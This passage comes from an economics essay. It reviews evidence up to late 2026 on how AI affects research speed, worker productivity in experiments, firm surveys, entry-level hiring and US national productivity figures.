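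Companies can also describe the same private figures in different ways. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

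Counts of output are a poor measure of AI's effect on productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming each line is as good as before, Kwa estimates from his models that coding tools have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues disagree.

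Greenspan's committee had to wait for better productivity statistics in the 1990s because nobody had them yet. The evidence about AI research at Anthropic already exists, so outsiders could judge it today if the company published it. Waiting will not help them if the company never does.

### From discoveries to growth

Even a well-documented doubling in the speed of AI research would not settle whether AI is transforming the economy. Better models raise output only when people use them to make something that other people want. Diane Coyle, in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), accepts that AI has immense potential for discovery but argues that its effect on growth depends on how much people value what it discovers. By that standard, a cheap treatment for a common disease would contribute far more to growth than the refutation of the Exponential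 Time Hypothesis.

Coyle also expects a successful technology to shrink as a share of the economy because it becomes so cheap. In the mid-nineteenth century people had to work about three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light, but by the late twentieth century they needed less than half a second. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2 percent of Britain's output, and printing 0.5 percent. Coyle concludes that both are fundamental to the economy but no longer drive its growth.

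Her figures measure what people pay for electricity, which is much less than what they would lose without it. Fogel asked how much the economy would have lost without railroads, and the same question applies to electricity. Britain's output would fall by far more than 2 percent without it. Similarly, AI research could become very cheap and take up a tiny share of national income while much other work came to depend on it.

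## 2023 to 2026: what studies of AI in tasks, firms and jobs have found

Most people who use AI at work use it for ordinary tasks such as answering customers, writing code and drafting documents. Economists have studied these uses since 2023. Some experiments found large gains, most executives see no effect on their companies, and employers have cut back on hiring young people in some occupations. These findings can all be true because the studies compare different groups over different periods.

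### A clear gain in customer support

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond carried out the best-known study of AI in a real workplace, one of the two experiments behind Frey's argument about checking. A software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Some agents got it months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

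Suppose the agents who get the assistant go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.4, while those still waiting go from 2.0 to 2.1. The first group would probably have reached about 2.1 without the assistant, so its estimated effect is 0.3 problems an hour, or about 14 percent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

The numbers in the example are invented, but the study's actual estimate was also about 14 percent, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The data covered 5,179 agents. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on AI in product management, reports that new and less skilled agents gained the most and the best agents gained little. Weaker agents seem to have learned from the assistant what stronger ones already did. *Generative AI in Action*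 (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

The software company recorded how many problems each agent solved, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the tool. It is good evidence that AI raised output in this job, and the economists found it without years of data. But it comes from one company, and the assistant used a language model older than ChatGPT, so the 14 percent figure is a poor guide to the effect of current models. The result also does not show whether the company went on to hire fewer agents.

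### A loss among experienced programmers

The other experiment Frey used came from METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's research. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. They then calculated:

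*change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1*

The programmers in METR's study took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

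The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the study gives fairly good evidence that AI slowed these programmers down but only a rough idea of how much. The programmers were also unusual because they already knew their projects very well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality rules. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

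An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested 96 of the company's engineers on a complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21 percent, again with a wide margin of error. Better models cannot explain the difference, because Google's tools dated from the summer of 2024, while METR's programmers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. The task and the programmers' knowledge of the code probably mattered more.

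The 19 percent figure is now out of date, but the finding that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their work may hold for longer, because it concerns people rather than software. They had timed their own tasks and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Many later studies of firms and jobs rely on people's own estimates of how AI has affected them.

### The vanishing comparison group

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can carry out a whole programming task. Ten of the original programmers took part, along with 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

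| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, original programmers | Late 2025, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% shorter | 4% shorter |
| Confidence interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates point to a gain, though neither rules out a small loss. But METR called its data an unreliable guide because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the experiment, and 30 to 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

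One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI.

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 80 hours | 40 hours | 50% |
| The eight tasks the programmer submits | 40 hours | 36 hours | 10% |

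The experiment can underestimate how much time AI saves, even if the researcher assigns the eight tasks at random and times them perfectly, because it leaves out the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that programmers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much. The lower pay may also have driven some people away. Programmers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long any one task had taken, and the quality of the finished work sometimes differed with and without AI. Kwa's higher estimate for AI researchers comes from his models rather than a trial.

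To get around part of the problem, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from choosing their tasks but make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI.

The longer researchers wait, the harder it becomes to find people who work without AI to use as a comparison. In the early 1980s, researchers could easily have compared accountants who used spreadsheets with accountants who didn't. By early 2026, about three years after ChatGPT's release, METR was already struggling to find programmers who would work without AI. Better national statistics will arrive in time, but researchers won't be able to go back and run the experiments they missed while enough people still worked without AI.

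### What executives have noticed

Gains in single tasks should eventually reach the companies that pay for them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) ran the largest survey of whether they have, reported in *Firm Data on AI*, with three central banks and an Australian university. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

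About 69 percent of the firms used some kind of AI. Yet about nine in ten executives said it had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years, and about the same share said so of productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee.

To calculate an average, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. On this scale, AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over three years and had barely changed employment. Since 89 percent of firms reported no effect on productivity, the other 11 percent must have averaged a gain of about 2.6 percent.

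This survey has a strong sample. Staff check who the respondents are and don't pay them, which matters because paid online surveys of business leaders can attract many impostors. The executives' reports of their sales and hiring have also matched official figures for about ten years.

It is less certain that executives can judge the effect of AI. An executive knows what the firm sold last year but has to guess what it would have sold without AI. METR's programmers could not make this kind of estimate accurately even for two-hour tasks. Small gains are also easy to miss. If staff use AI in 5 percent of their working hours and get a quarter more done in those hours, output rises by 1.25 percent, which most firms could not distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

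The three-year period also includes many months in which firms used AI little or not at all. In Britain, the share of firms using it rose from 61 to 71 percent during 2025. At the end of that year, the executives surveyed still used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The survey is good evidence that AI had not greatly changed most firms by the start of 2026, since their leaders would have noticed, but it cannot rule out gains of one or two percent.

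The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent. Yotzov and colleagues point out that these executives have forecast their own sales and hiring well in the past. But those forecasts were about ordinary business conditions, and few of them have had to predict the effects of a new technology that changes this quickly. In the United States, executives expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 1.2 percent, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent.

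### Why surveys of adoption disagree

The figure of 69 percent is one of many. Yotzov and colleagues list earlier estimates of how many firms use AI, including two from the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, one from Britain's statistics office, one from the Institute of Directors, a British business group, and one from the consulting firm McKinsey:

| Survey | Date | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
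| Census Bureau, United States | February 2024 | 5% |
| Census Bureau, United States | December 2025 | 18% |
| Statistics office, Britain | 2023 | 9% |
| Institute of Directors, Britain | 2025 | 49% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, United States only | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | 2025 | 88% |

Adoption is rising quickly, so timing explains some of the differences, but not why two surveys of American firms, taken within weeks of each other, found adoption rates of 18 and 78 percent.

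The share of firms counted as AI users depends on how a survey defines AI use. A firm counted as a user if its executive ticked any one of several technologies, including image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41 percent of firms said they used language models to produce text. McKinsey counted any organisation that used AI in at least one part of its business. Under rules like these, a bakery that makes a poster with an image generator once a month counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around AI.

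The mix of firms surveyed also affects the result, because most firms are small and large ones adopt AI more often. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each, and ten of the small firms and nine of the large ones use AI. A survey that counts every firm equally would find that 19 percent use AI, but those firms employ 83 percent of all workers. A survey that reaches mostly large firms would find an adoption rate closer to 83 percent, even if everyone answered honestly. In the Census Bureau's survey of February 2024, 5 percent of firms used AI, and they employed 9 percent of workers.

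The answer also depends on who responds to the survey. In Danish surveys, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that about 41 percent of workers in jobs well suited to chatbots had used one at work even though their employer did nothing to promote it. A manager at such a workplace could truthfully say that the company had not adopted AI.

None of these numbers is simply wrong, but they measure different things, so a change in one survey over time is more informative than a comparison between two surveys. For judging economic effects, the share of working hours in which people use AI would be more useful than the share of firms that use it, because it better indicates how much work AI could have changed.

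### Has the mix of jobs changed?

If AI were quickly eliminating some occupations and expanding others, the national mix of jobs would shift. Economists often measure such a shift by the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. For example, if clerks fell from 20 to 18 percent of the workforce, while accountants rose from 10 to 11 percent and all other workers rose from 70 to 71 percent, 2 percent of workers would have to change occupation.

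The Budget Lab at Yale University compared how quickly the mix of occupations changed after ChatGPT's launch with how quickly it changed after the arrival of computers and of the internet. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers' article for Brookings, reports that the mix had changed only marginally faster than in the earlier periods. The faster change began before ChatGPT came out, so AI may not be the main reason for it.

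This study covers the whole workforce and does not rely on guesses about who uses AI. It is strong evidence against sudden, widespread disruption in the first 33 months, up to the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence of how large the change will eventually be, because computers also changed office work slowly, and most of the fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks came after 1995.

A large change in a small group can also barely affect a national average, and the most disputed finding about AI and jobs is about one such group.

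### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent after November 2022, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, when there would have been 110 if the two sets of occupations had kept pace:

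*shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19 percent*

The same calculation gave 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable shortfall.

This can be consistent with the Budget Lab's result. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs (10 percent × 57 percent × 11 percent), which is hard to see in the national mix of jobs.

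Employers did this by hiring less, not by firing young people. Departures from exposed jobs also fell, but hiring fell more. Pay in these jobs hardly changed, though people who would once have got them may have lost income because they had to take worse jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, found that employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

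### Is AI the cause?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and AI is not the only thing that changed after 2022. Interest rates rose sharply that year, technology companies cut back after a hiring boom, and many offices kept remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. They did test several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusting for one difference at a time:

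| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and leaving out technology firms hardly changes the result. Remote work explains only a little of the gap, though another study, by Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, used online career profiles and job adverts and found that it explains much more.

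Adjusting for education cuts the gap in half, much as Krueger's pay premium for computer users shrank when he compared more similar workers. With all three adjustments, the estimate is no longer clearly different from zero. AI may still have caused part of the gap. Language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that people learn at college, so AI may be harming occupations with many graduates, and adjusting for education would then remove part of that effect. But the pandemic may also have harmed students' education, which would have hurt the same occupations even without AI. The true figure could be close to either end of the range, and there is no way to tell which from these data.

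The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and then began to fall back. It had returned to its earlier level by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then fell by about another 17 points. If firms had only been correcting for the boom, the fall should have stopped in November 2022, but it began before AI could have caused it. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, notes that other researchers have found similar drops in hiring in the United States and Britain, but it dates their start to 2022, a year in which ChatGPT was available for only one month.

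The best evidence that AI reduced young people's employment comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. We would not expect this difference if interest rates or remote work had caused the decline.

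The ADP payroll sample overrepresents large firms and leaves out new ones, which may be hiring some of the young people whom large firms turned away. Between 2022 and 2024, a large government survey found a gap of only 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, so the drop in entry-level hiring is probably real in those industries, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

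### Did the firms that adopted AI cut the jobs?

An exposure score measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. If AI caused the fall in entry-level jobs, firms that adopted it should have cut those jobs more than similar firms that did not. ADP's records do not identify the firms, so researchers could not use the records to check this.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in Denmark in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. In late 2024 they received about 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked each person's answers to government records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024.

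Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. Total employment, hiring and departures did not differ either, even at workplaces that had bought their own chatbot and trained their staff to use it. This is the best evidence so far that the fall in entry-level jobs had another cause, at least in its first two years.

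This study is also the source of Imas's point that the time workers saved had not shown up in their earnings or hours. Its estimates rule out average effects of more than 2 percent on either. About 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some of those tasks were new, such as checking a chatbot's output or, among teachers, detecting homework students had written with AI. About 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them extra work.

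Humlum and Vestergaard follow the same people from before ChatGPT, so lasting differences between users and non-users cannot produce a false effect as they did in the German study of pencils. However, about 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, compared with 76 percent at workplaces that encouraged their use but did nothing more. The study therefore compares workplaces where AI was more and less common, and would tend to understate the difference between full use and none. METR had trouble finding people who would work without AI, and the Danish study may have a milder form of the same problem.

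Firms that have not adopted AI may also hire less because of it. They may lose customers to competitors that use AI, or delay hiring because they expect to adopt it soon. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could then show no difference in hiring, even though AI had reduced it at both.

The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones. They cover a period when most people used chatbots for help with single questions or drafts, before agents that carry out whole tasks became common. A null result for 2024 is therefore compatible with a gap that was still widening in 2026. Repeating the Danish comparison with newer records would be the best available test of whether AI is causing the fall in entry-level hiring, but it would work only if enough workplaces in these occupations still make little use of AI.

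## 2022 to 2026: AI and the national productivity figures

Output per hour worked in the United States grew about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 percent a year from mid-2022, according to Chad Syverson's August 2026 article for the Economic Innovation Group. Ten years at the faster rate would leave output per person about 7 percent higher than ten years at the slower one. Few economists deny that growth has picked up, but economists disagree about how much of the increase AI caused and whether the faster growth will last.

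The latest figures do not settle either point. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent, well above the 2.8 percent economists had expected, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the year to that quarter at only 2.1 percent. In August, Newsroom America reported a second-quarter figure of 1.4 percent, which had been revised to 2.1 percent by November. That revision is as large as the difference between Syverson's two rates.

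Together these numbers imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of almost 3 percent from April to September 2026, up from about 1.4 percent in the previous six months. Whether there seems to be a boom therefore depends on which half of the year one looks at.

### The claim that the gains had arrived

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had reviewed the productivity paradox in 1993, argued in the Financial Times that AI's gains were becoming visible in the national figures. Marginal Revolution's *“You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics”* (2026) quotes his reasoning. Statisticians had just lowered their count of new jobs by about 403,000, while GDP was still growing strongly, by his figure at 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the earlier average of 1.4 percent.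 *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thought the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, when companies begin to profit from their earlier spending on training and reorganisation.

The job revision removed 403,000 jobs from the count, but about 160 million Americans have jobs, so it raises output per worker by only a quarter of one percent. Most of the jump to 2.7 percent depended on the estimate of output, and the official productivity figure for the year was not yet out. In March, The Economist used GDP and total hours worked to estimate productivity growth of about 1.9 percent for the same year, in an article The Nightly reprinted as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The article adds that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage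 points in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the pattern Brynjolfsson described is fairly common.

The size of the rise depends heavily on which years an economist compares. The figures are percentages per year, except in the last column:

| | Earlier growth | Recent growth | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | 1.4 (previous decade) | 2.7 (2025) | +1.3 |
| Luck | 1.3 (2013 to 2019) | 2.4 (since 2022) | +1.1 |
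| Syverson | 1.5 (2010s) | 2.2 (since mid-2022) | +0.7 |
| The Economist | 2.0 (long-run average) | 1.9 (2025) | −0.1 |

Brynjolfsson finds the largest rise partly because he compares a single year with a decade. With the usual quarterly noise, a four-quarter average is typically off by about two percentage points, so neither estimate for 2025 is good evidence of a new trend. Syverson's four-year average is more reliable, though it could exaggerate the rise if productivity was unusually low in mid-2022, just after the pandemic. But Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, gets almost the same result, 2.1 percent a year, by starting at the end of 2019. He gave that figure at a seminar reported by Feng (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") on the Chinese business site Yicai.

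The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. That is a reason to check his numbers, which others can do from public data. The article also raises a more serious objection, that even a real rise in productivity might have nothing to do with AI.

### Workers whom companies had kept on

Philip Luck proposed a different cause in his July analysis for CSIS. He thinks many companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 (known as labor hoarding) because they expected demand to recover, and then reduced the surplus.

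Suppose a company needs 90 people to fill its orders but employs 100. Over three years, ten of them leave and the company does not replace them. It produces as much as before, so output per worker rises by 11 percent, or about 3.6 percent a year. Output per worker then stops rising because the company has no surplus workers left.

Luck's main evidence is that labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output grew at roughly the same pace as before. In the computer boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year from its usual 3 percent. Luck finds that today's figures look more like those after the financial crisis, when companies raised productivity by cutting hours. He also rejects the reply that AI is at the stage computers had reached before their boom, because hours were still rising between 1987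 and 1995 and are now falling.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the American labor force was growing in the 1990s and has now almost stopped growing. Output growth normally slows when an economy adds few workers. If output keeps growing at the old rate, something must be making up for the missing workers, and it might be technology.

When fewer people join the workforce, each worker has more equipment, which might also explain part of the rise in productivity without either AI or hoarded workers. If capital earns 40 percent of income, slowing the growth of hours by 1.3 points raises the growth of output per hour by about 0.5 points for as long as the stock of equipment keeps growing at its old pace. The actual effect must have been smaller, since Luck found that capital was growing more slowly too.

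His more direct test compares industries. Growth in hours later slowed the most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. This link is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when he accounted for each industry's AI exposure. It is good evidence that the end of hoarding held back hiring, but because the test measures changes in hours, it does not show that the same industries produced the rise in productivity. Some of the link may also be automatic, because an industry with an unusually large workforce in 2021 had more room to return to normal, whatever the reason for the excess.

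If Luck's explanation is right, productivity growth should fall back as hiring returns to normal, because companies will eventually run out of surplus workers from 2021 to shed. It had not clearly fallen back by the third quarter of 2026, five years later, which is slight evidence against his explanation.

### Working harder or working better

Total factor productivity should be a better guide to technology than output per hour, but it also rises when companies use their staff and machines more intensively. A factory that runs its machines for 16 hours a day instead of 15 gets more output from the same equipment, and ordinary growth accounting treats the extra output as if the factory had improved its methods. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that tries to remove this effect:

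*adjusted growth = growth of total factor productivity − growth in how hard companies use workers and equipment*

Luck reports adjusted growth of only 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent.

A single year is as noisy here as it was in Brynjolfsson's estimate, so the earlier years matter too. The economics blog Noahpinion notes that the adjusted measure rose in 2023 and 2024 and then weakened in 2025. Growth in the official measure, which has no such adjustment, also slowed, from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025, according to Wichita Liberty's *America’s Economic Engine Is Still Running*. Both measures therefore slowed as more companies adopted AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were already the main source of growth.

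Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reached a similar conclusion from his own calculations. In July, before the strong third quarter, he told Feng that the gains in output per hour in 2024 and 2025 had not come from total factor productivity, and that total factor productivity was falling in 2026.

The San Francisco Fed's own economists are more hopeful. Their *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model much like Kahn and Rich's to estimate the probability that the economy is in a period of fast growth. At the end of 2025 that probability was about 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on adjusted total factor productivity. The economists then ran the model on data that stopped in 1997. Both probabilities were rising then, and the one based on output per hour was higher, as it is today. Because a boom followed in the 1990s,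 they see grounds for "cautious optimism".

Output per hour now looks stronger than total factor productivity, as it did in 1997, but this comparison relies on a single boom that the economists already knew about. Testing whether the pattern is a good sign would require running the San Francisco model on data that stop at the dates of Kahn and Rich's three false alarms. If the same pattern appeared at those dates, the resemblance to 1997 would mean very little.

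### Have the industries that use AI done better?

If AI is raising national productivity, productivity should have grown most in the industries that use AI most. Economists can check this without waiting for a long run of national data by comparing many industries over the same few years.

Luck tested six measures of AI exposure, one of them based on about two million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where productivity had accelerated or growth in hours had slowed by 2024, the latest year with detailed figures. He concludes that AI had not had effects large enough to move whole industries by then, but accepts that it may have had smaller ones inside companies.

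Syverson used a survey of actual AI adoption, which is a better measure here because many people in exposed jobs do not use AI. He also weighted each sector by its share of hours worked. If a sector with 10 percent of all hours raises its productivity growth from 1 percent a year to 3 percent, it adds 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth. He compared each sector's contribution in 2019 to 2025 with its contribution in 2007 to 2019.

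Sectors that had adopted more AI improved more, but the link was weak enough that chance could explain it. Much of the weakness came from retail, which uses little AI and improved a great deal. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns that leaving retail out puts him on "thin statistical ice", and he is right, because removing the case that fits a pattern worst makes the pattern look stronger. Retail's improvement also shows that sectors can speed up for reasons other than AI.

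Syverson's later period begins in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and includes the pandemic. The heaviest users of AI are information, finance and professional services, where people could also work from home most easily, so remote work may explain some of their gains. A version of the pencil test would be to check whether AI adoption in 2025 also "predicts" which sectors improved between 2019 and 2022. If it does, something other than AI must explain the link.

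The two economists disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luck found no link between AI and productivity in data up to 2024, and Syverson found an uncertain one in data up to 2025. A small effect that began recently would fit both results.

The optimists' most striking number comes from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker in that sector rose by 13.7 percent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector's productivity nearly always grows quickly. Its growth averaged 7.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2026, against 1.2 percent for the economy. The sector's latest lead of 11.5 points was therefore 5 points larger than its usual lead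 of about 6.5.

That extra growth could have little to do with workers using AI. The sector includes data centers, which sell a lot of computing power and employ few people. When companies rent more computing power to run AI models, the sector's output per worker rises even if nobody there works differently. The sector also has only 1.8 percent of the country's jobs. With a weighting like Syverson's, 5 extra points of growth in the sector add about 0.1 points to national growth. Weighting by output would give a larger figure, since the sector's workers produce more than most.

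Timing is the best evidence against AI as the original cause. Productivity growth picked up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Syverson notes that AI investment was still small then, and that Americans had begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also judge that the pickup mostly has older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, though they expect it to become large and lasting. AI could still be a cause of productivity growth in 2026, because the earlier causes may have faded as AI's effect grew.

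### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies spend so much on it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that Americans now spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centers and the equipment in them. Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom.

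By the third quarter of 2026, spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but Furman assumes that 75 percent of that extra spending went on imports. When a company buys a $100,000 server from abroad, statisticians add $100,000 to investment and subtract $100,000 for the import, so GDP does not change. On that assumption, the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Rising share prices, which make people feel richer and spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

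The Economist's March article cites an earlier, much higher estimate by Furman that data centers and related investment accounted for roughly 90 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That estimate compares the growth of this spending with the growth of GDP. Unlike the November estimate, it does not account for where the equipment came from or what else companies and households would have bought. People who quote it as the amount of growth the country would have lost without AI are misusing it.

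Neither estimate measures what AI does for the people who use it. Furman addressed that question in November, writing that he was beginning to see a small increase in what the economy could produce, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". In July he had guessed that AI might have added a total of half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. Productivity grew about 0.6 points a year faster than the old rate of 1.5 percent over those six and a half years, which adds up to roughly 4 points. If his guess is right, AI explains about an eighth of that improvement.

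The San Francisco economists attribute the rise in output per hour to better tools, while Luck found that the country's capital was growing more slowly. Furman's investment figures help reconcile these findings. He reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023 and 2024 to 16.1 percent. AI companies have been getting far more equipment while other businesses have been investing less, so a surge in AI spending need not mean better tools for most workers.

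### The optimists' replies

The optimists' main reply is that companies are making intangible investments in AI that nobody records. Even Luck acknowledges that his capital figures would be misleading if statisticians were missing much of this spending.

Hiding one percentage point of growth for one year would take about 1 percent more of everyone's working time, or 24 minutes a week for a full-time worker, which is quite possible. Hiding a point every year for three years would take about 72 extra minutes a week by the third year. This is less plausible for 2023 to 2025, when most companies used AI little or not at all, but it might happen as companies reorganise around AI.

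This reply also conflicts with Brynjolfsson's. Measured growth might be too low during a period of unrecorded investment and high during a harvest phase, but an economy cannot be mainly in both stages at once. Syverson thinks it is too early to say with much precision where AI is on the curve.

Furman told Feng that companies fall into three groups. Some have lost productivity because they hired many people to work out how to use AI and haven't yet succeeded. Most have not adopted it on any scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned to use it and made large gains. If all companies were the same size, and 10 percent of them raised their productivity by 8 percent, 20 percent lost 2 percent, and the rest saw no change, the total gain would be 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4 percent, which is too small to see in the national figures.

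Furman expects the struggling companies to learn and the others to follow, even if AI models stop improving. His 10 percent figure is close to the 11 percent of executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had affected productivity at their firms, although the average gain at those firms was only about 2.6 percent. If he is right, repeated surveys should show the successful group growing within a year or two, long before anyone can detect a new national trend.

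### Which forecasts can the data already tell apart?

Forecasters have not predicted productivity well so far. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that surveyed professionals took until 2000 to recognise the computer boom, and that by 2023 they had cut their long-run forecast for productivity growth to 1.3 percent a year, just as growth may have been picking up.

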